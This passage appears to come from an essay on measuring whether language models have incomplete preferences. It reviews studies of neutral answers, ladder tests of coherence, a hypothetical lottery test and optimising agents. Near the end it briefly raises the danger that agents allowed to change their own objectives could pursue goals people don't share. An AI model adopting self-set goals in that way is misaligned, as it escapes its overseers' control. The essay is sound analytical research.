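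Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings. When every choice was forced, agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models. Allowing neutral answers only in the questions about values raised agreement markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. We would expect this if models settle undecided cases differently in abstract questions and in concrete dilemmas, because neutral answers remove those cases from the stated ranking. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well brought agreement close to zero or below for many models. Too few choices then remained to rank 16 values reliably, so the low agreement doesn't show that these models contradict themselves.

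An answer of "Depends" doesn't necessarily indicate incomparability. Someone with complete preferences over actions might put privacy first when a stranger asks about a patient's diagnosis, and protection first when a child's life is at risk. If asked which value generally takes priority, she should answer "Depends". The dilemmas are more specific, but their answer option is "It depends / cannot decide", which covers both needing more details and being unable to rank the actions.

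The "Equal" answers need checking too. Suppose a model answers "Equal" for privacy and respect, and for respect and truthfulness, but ranks truthfulness above privacy. If both "Equal" answers were ties, truthfulness and privacy would also tie, so at least one of those answers is not a tie. Mahajan and colleagues have published the models' answers, so researchers could count how often this happens.

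Models seem much less likely to leave a decision to chance. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney. The models rarely expressed indecision, even when they could choose to flip a coin, and did so less often than people. Further training on a small number of human decisions made the models express more indecision but didn't fully reproduce the human pattern. These results are compatible with the high rates of neutral answers in the other study, because a coin flip, unlike "Depends", settles who gets the kidney. A model that cannot rank the patients has no particular reason to prefer a coin flip to naming one of them.

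Dickerson and colleagues also found that 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for eight models. This difference is weak evidence about indecision because the human answers came from many people, who may simply disagree with one another, while each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

### Reasoning about someone else's incomplete preferences

A model may also fail to report incomparability because it doesn't recognise it. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested how well GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B reason about preferences that the prompt describes.

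In one task, a language model reads an agent's ranking of single items and has to say which of two bundles the agent prefers. Suppose Ann ranks four items, from best to worst, as a, b, c and d, and the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. She must prefer {a, c} to {b, d}, because a is better than b and c is better than d. But if the model has to compare {a, d} with {b, c}, the correct answer is that her ranking doesn't determine which she prefers. If the items are worth 10, 4, 3 and 1 to her, {a, d} is worth 11 and {b, c} is worth 7. If they are worth 10, 9, 8 and 1, {a, d} is still worth 11 but {b, c} is worth 17.

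The models almost never gave this answer. For every type of ranking, every model chose the bundle with the best single item in at least 80% of responses. They did so even when that bundle had only one item and the other had 20. They seldom stated that they were making an assumption. Hosseini and colleagues marked such answers wrong even when the model stated its assumption, but counting those as correct made little difference. Letting the models write and run code didn't help, because they built the same assumption into their programs.

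In another task, the prompt lists some pairwise comparisons, and the model has to determine whether one item is better than another by finding a chain of comparisons from one to the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave a definite answer when no chain existed, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and labelled items incomparable when a chain did exist. Adding a multiple-choice option for insufficient information helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise undetermined pairs, but it led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even for pairs with a definite answer. Offering such an option may therefore create apparent indecision as well as reveal it.

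These tasks test reasoning about incomplete preferences, and the correct answers don't depend on the model's own preferences. Ann may even have a complete ranking of the bundles that the prompt doesn't give. A model's score therefore doesn't show whether its own preferences are complete. The results do give a reason to distrust a model's confident reports of its preferences, because a model that rarely identifies when a ranking doesn't follow from someone else's preferences may also state a ranking of its own without having one.

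### Improving an option in steps

The small-improvement test checks whether a choice changes when one option gets better, so it doesn't need a special response. In the closest published study, *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into a ladder of seven versions, from worst (T1) to best (T7). In one ladder, the original outcome (T4) is that a human is happy for ten minutes, and the versions range from a faint flicker of contentment during that time to the most intense happiness of their life.

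They then compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking about each pair ten times in each order. When comparing steps of the same ladder, the models ranked them correctly 97.3% of the time on average. A model passes the main test for a ladder and an alternative if its rate of choosing the ladder item never falls from one step to the next. On average, the 16 model configurations passed in 59.5% of cases. GPT-5.4-Nano passed in 25.3% without reasoning and 58.2% with it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning passed most often, in 80.1%.

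Ajayi and colleagues conclude that the models' values are less coherent than Mazeika and colleagues claimed. An online summary of the study, MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between the happiness ladder and saving one alligator. The model chose happiness less often at T4 than at T3, and less often at T7 than at T6. If such a drop takes a model from mostly choosing the ladder item to mostly rejecting it, the choices form a cycle, such as T4 over T3, T3 over the alligator, and the alligator over T4.

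The beer and wine consumer produced the same kind of cycle, even though his judgments were transitive. Suppose that the model's judgments are also transitive, that it judges T4 strictly better than T3, and that it satisfies compatibility. Then the same reasoning shows that it cannot rank either T3 or T4 against the alligator. What Ajayi and colleagues count as incoherence could therefore be incomparability.

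The drops could also be error. Most were probably small, because the curves usually stayed close to ones that never fall, and Ajayi and colleagues accept that some neighbouring steps may be too similar for a model to tell apart. The differences between topics look more like conflict. Scores were lower for religion and personal freedom than for life and species, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training data contain more disagreement about the first two topics. But this evidence is weak, because the study had only one ladder for religion, three for personal freedom and four for life and species.

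The pass rate is a poor guide to incomparability. An undecided model that tossed a fair coin in every trial would pass only about 0.2% of the time, because seven random shares rarely come out in rising order, while one that always rejected the ladder item would pass every time, because a flat curve never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the steps within ladders correctly more than 98% of the time, but its average curve against the fixed alternatives was notably flat, and it had the smallest share of clear upward trends of all the models. Its pass rate may be high partly because improvements seldom changed its choices.

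We would expect flat curves if the model can't rank the ladder item and the alternative, but also if one of the two is so much better that no step on the ladder makes up the difference. To tell these explanations apart, we need a ladder long enough for the choice to change at both ends.

### A hypothetical test with lotteries

Probabilities provide such a ladder. The test described here is a hypothetical illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

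A town can keep its library open for another year, or take a gamble that keeps its hospital open with probability p. If the gamble fails, both close. The researcher first checks that the model chooses the hospital over the library, and the library over losing both, when each outcome is certain. The test then has two parts:

1. *Compare the library with the gamble.* Raise p from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points. At each step, ask the question 50 times in each order, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary.
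2. *Compare gambles with each other.* Ask the model to choose between neighbouring values of p, such as 30% and 40%, again in both orders.

Suppose two models choose the gamble over the library at these rates:

| Chance of saving the hospital | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
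| Model 2 | 0% | 4% | 48% | 52% | 47% | 51% | 53% | 96% | 100% |

When the researcher compares neighbouring gambles, both models choose the higher chance 99% of the time.

Model 1 could be indifferent between the library and a 50% chance of saving the hospital. Model 2 can be indifferent at no more than one value of p, because a higher chance of saving the hospital is better. If it were indifferent at 40%, it would strictly prefer the gamble at 50%, 60% and 70%, and would choose it almost every time. Its choices hardly change over a wide range of p, which is evidence against indifference.

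Ordinary noise is also a poor explanation. In the Bradley–Terry model, choosing a 40% chance over a 30% chance 99% of the time implies a score difference of about 4.6. If the language model chooses the gamble over the library 48% of the time at 30%, it should then do so 99% of the time at 40%, but the invented figure is 52%. A Thurstone model could give the library a very noisy utility, but if we fit that noise to the figures at 20% and 80%, it predicts that the language model chooses the gamble about 12% of the time at 30% and 88% at 70%, which is far from the even split in the table.

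A rival explanation, based on the mixture idea of Chawla and colleagues, also fits well. Suppose Model 2 draws one of two complete rankings for each answer. The library is worth a 25% chance of saving the hospital in one ranking and a 75% chance in the other. Each ranking produces half of the answers, so the model chooses the gamble about half the time when the chance of saving the hospital is between 30% and 70%.

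To test whether the model keeps one ranking for a whole conversation, the researcher can ask about all the values of p in a single conversation. If it does, its answers should switch once, near 25% or 75%. A model that picks at random on each question would give jumbled answers, such as the gamble at 40% and the library at 60%. But a model can see its earlier answers and might repeat them for consistency, so a single switch would not prove that it keeps one ranking.

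### How the test could mislead

A model might treat every chance from 30% to 70% as "maybe". It could still pass the second part of the test, because choosing between two gambles on the same prize only requires comparing two printed numbers. To check for this, the researcher can replace the library with a promise to save the hospital if a fair coin lands heads. A model that distinguishes these chances should switch near 50%. If its choices are flat here too, the flat range in the main test isn't evidence that the model finds the library and the hospital incomparable.

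Language models can follow such numbers in some settings. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, the relative odds of the two answer labels moved smoothly and in the right direction as one investment gradually changed into another. But every option in that study was a set of numbers, so the result may not carry over to a choice between a library and a hospital.

Averaging the two orders can also hide a habit of favoring one position, as in other forced choices. Comparing the gambles separately limits how much this habit can explain. If the model picks a 40% chance over a 30% chance in both orders, the habit is weaker than its preference for ten more percentage points. If the habit is equally strong in every question, it therefore can't hide the difference between a 30% and a 70% chance. But if the habit is stronger when the options are of different kinds, this comparison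 can't rule it out as an explanation.

A further difficulty is that a model's answers can depend on how a question is asked. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of what a person wants in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They asked for the most the person would pay for each item, and separately for the price change that would make two offers equally good. Suppose a model says the person would pay up to $300 for a flight priced at $250 and up to $400 for one priced at $320. The person would gain $50 from the first flight and $80 from the second, so the second could cost $30 more before the offers were equally good. If the model instead answers $100, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

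Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies of this kind across all six models, mainly between the two types of question. Repeating a prompt doesn't remove them, because repetition reduces only the random variation around each average. Rewording the question in the lottery test could similarly shift the ends of the flat range. A range that appears under several wordings is better evidence than one that appears under a single wording, however often the researcher repeats the prompt.

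Model 1's sharp switch doesn't show that its preferences are complete. A model that can't rank the library against the gamble at any chance from 20% to 80% would produce almost the same row of the table if it always settled those cases by taking the gamble when its chance is above 50%. So although a flat range of mixed answers can count against indifference, a model that shows no such range may still be unable to rank some pairs.

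Letting the model answer "equally good" or "I can't rank them" would help if it follows a fixed rule when forced to choose. If it says it can't rank the options at 40%, 50% and 60%, a tie can't explain all three answers, whatever it would do under a forced choice. This test requires the model to use the added answers accurately, and the multiple-choice results of Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some models do this better than others. To check, the researcher should include pairs with known answers, such as two identical options and two options where one is plainly better.

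### What a cognitive preference could mean for a language model

To infer a model's judgments from its choices, we also need to know what counts as a judgment. The simplest view is that a model's judgments are what it reports when asked. The neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* would then be evidence that its preferences are incomplete. But reports, like forced choices, change with the response format, and the model may have learned to sound undecided about moral questions whether or not it is.

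Another view is that cognitive preference is something inside the model that represents how good the options are and helps cause its answers. This could distinguish conflict from indifference when behaviour doesn't. In conflict, a researcher might find strong representations in favour of each option, while in indifference there might be none in favour of either. Hosseini and colleagues similarly can't tell from their results whether the models detect that a question has no answer and then override this, or never detect it. Only in the first case would a model have an internal judgment that doesn't show in its answers. To answer such questions, researchers would have to find the representations and show that changing them changes the choices.

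On a third view, a preference is only a compact summary of behaviour. The difference between indifference and incomparability is then a difference in what the model would do if an option improved or if its earlier trades affected what it could lose. This view avoids speculation about hidden judgments, but it requires a choice of which behaviour to summarise. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), the preferences of all five models matched their donation advice, but only two of the models were slightly more accurate on a question-answering test when accuracy benefited an entity they preferred. A summary based on the advice would therefore predict the test scores poorly.

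It may even be unclear whose preference the test measures. MINT Lab suggests that a base model, which has not yet been trained to be an assistant, combines many possible characters. If each character had a complete ranking, the gaps in the model's preference would come from disagreement between characters. MINT Lab cites as evidence the base version of GLM-4.5, which passed the ladder test only 10.1% of the time. But the researchers scored that model by its probabilities, so even a tiny drop could count as a failure. Its curves were also closer than average to ones that never fall, so the low score is weak support for the idea.

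The behavioural view is probably the safest starting point for the lottery test, because the test measures how choices respond to improvements. An evaluator would then need reports and internal evidence to decide whether a flat range comes from conflicting considerations, and whether a fixed rule reflects any judgment by the model.

### Agents built to optimise

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise incomparability, because their designers build them to optimise. Wang calls this limitation the Identification Problem, and uses "incommensurable" to mean incomparable in the sense used here.

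Many agents with several objectives combine them into one score. A self-driving car, for example, may add up weighted penalties for safety, comfort and energy use and take the path with the lowest total. Any two totals can be compared, so the agent always ranks one path above the other or rates them equal. Other agents use the Pareto method, which lists every option that no alternative beats on all objectives. Wang points out that this method doesn't identify incomparability either. A bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges are both on the list, whether a consumer prefers one, is indifferent or cannot rank them.

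Language models complicate the argument because they don't choose by maximising an explicit score over real options. Wang argues that a model asked to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona is playing the part of a decision maker and doesn't itself aim to enjoy either city. Even if we treat the model as a decision maker, Wang argues, an even split between its answers can't distinguish incomparability from uncertainty or equality. This is correct for a single pair, but Wang's broader claim that choice behaviour alone can't clearly distinguish them seems too strong. Choices across several menus or improvements can rule out indifference if we assume compatibility and transitive judgments, and Wang's own account of incomparability relies on the small-improvement test.

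The proposed solution is an ensemble, a group of scoring models that weigh the same objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option only if every model does. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for value for money and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 and 8. One model gives money a weight of 40% and the other gives it 60%:

| Option | Money weight 40% | Money weight 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 5.6 | 6.4 |
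| Barcelona | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (money score 9) | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Lisbon, much cheaper (money score 11) | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The two models choose differently between the original options, and still do after the small discount. After the large discount, both choose Lisbon. The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, and it gives a definite answer whenever one option is far better under every permitted weighting.

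This is a multi-utility representation with two functions, so the Identification Problem applies to agents with a single score or with no limits on the weights, not to optimisation in general. The hard part is choosing the range of weights. A wider range makes the agent undecided more often, and without further assumptions, designers can't infer the right range from the forced choices they usually collect from people. Wang similarly notes that a person who chooses Lisbon might prefer it, might have picked it arbitrarily, or might have decided on it through later deliberation.

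One could ask people to label incomparable options directly, but Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can distinguish incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and thinks that relying on a few experts would be undemocratic. Wang may be too pessimistic about ordinary respondents. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects may not have used "I don't know" only for incomparability, but their answers about identical gambles suggest that they didn't use it to mean indifference.

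A natural objection to the whole argument is that ordinary software has never recognised hard choices either, and few people mind. Wang accepts that differing from humans in this way isn't a fault in itself, but thinks it matters more for agents that handle a wider range of decisions with less supervision. Wang also accepts that an ensemble would probably be slower and more expensive, and that a car can't hand every hard choice to its driver.

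An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to act. It can ask a person, pick arbitrarily, or change its own objectives until it prefers one option. Wang calls the last approach "resolving" the choice and doubts that current agents can do it as people do, because designers set the rules by which an agent changes its objectives. Letting agents set those rules themselves could lead them to pursue goals that people don't share. Picking arbitrarily avoids this danger but exposes the agent to the harmful sequences of trades that Mandler describes, unless the agent keeps track of what it has given up.
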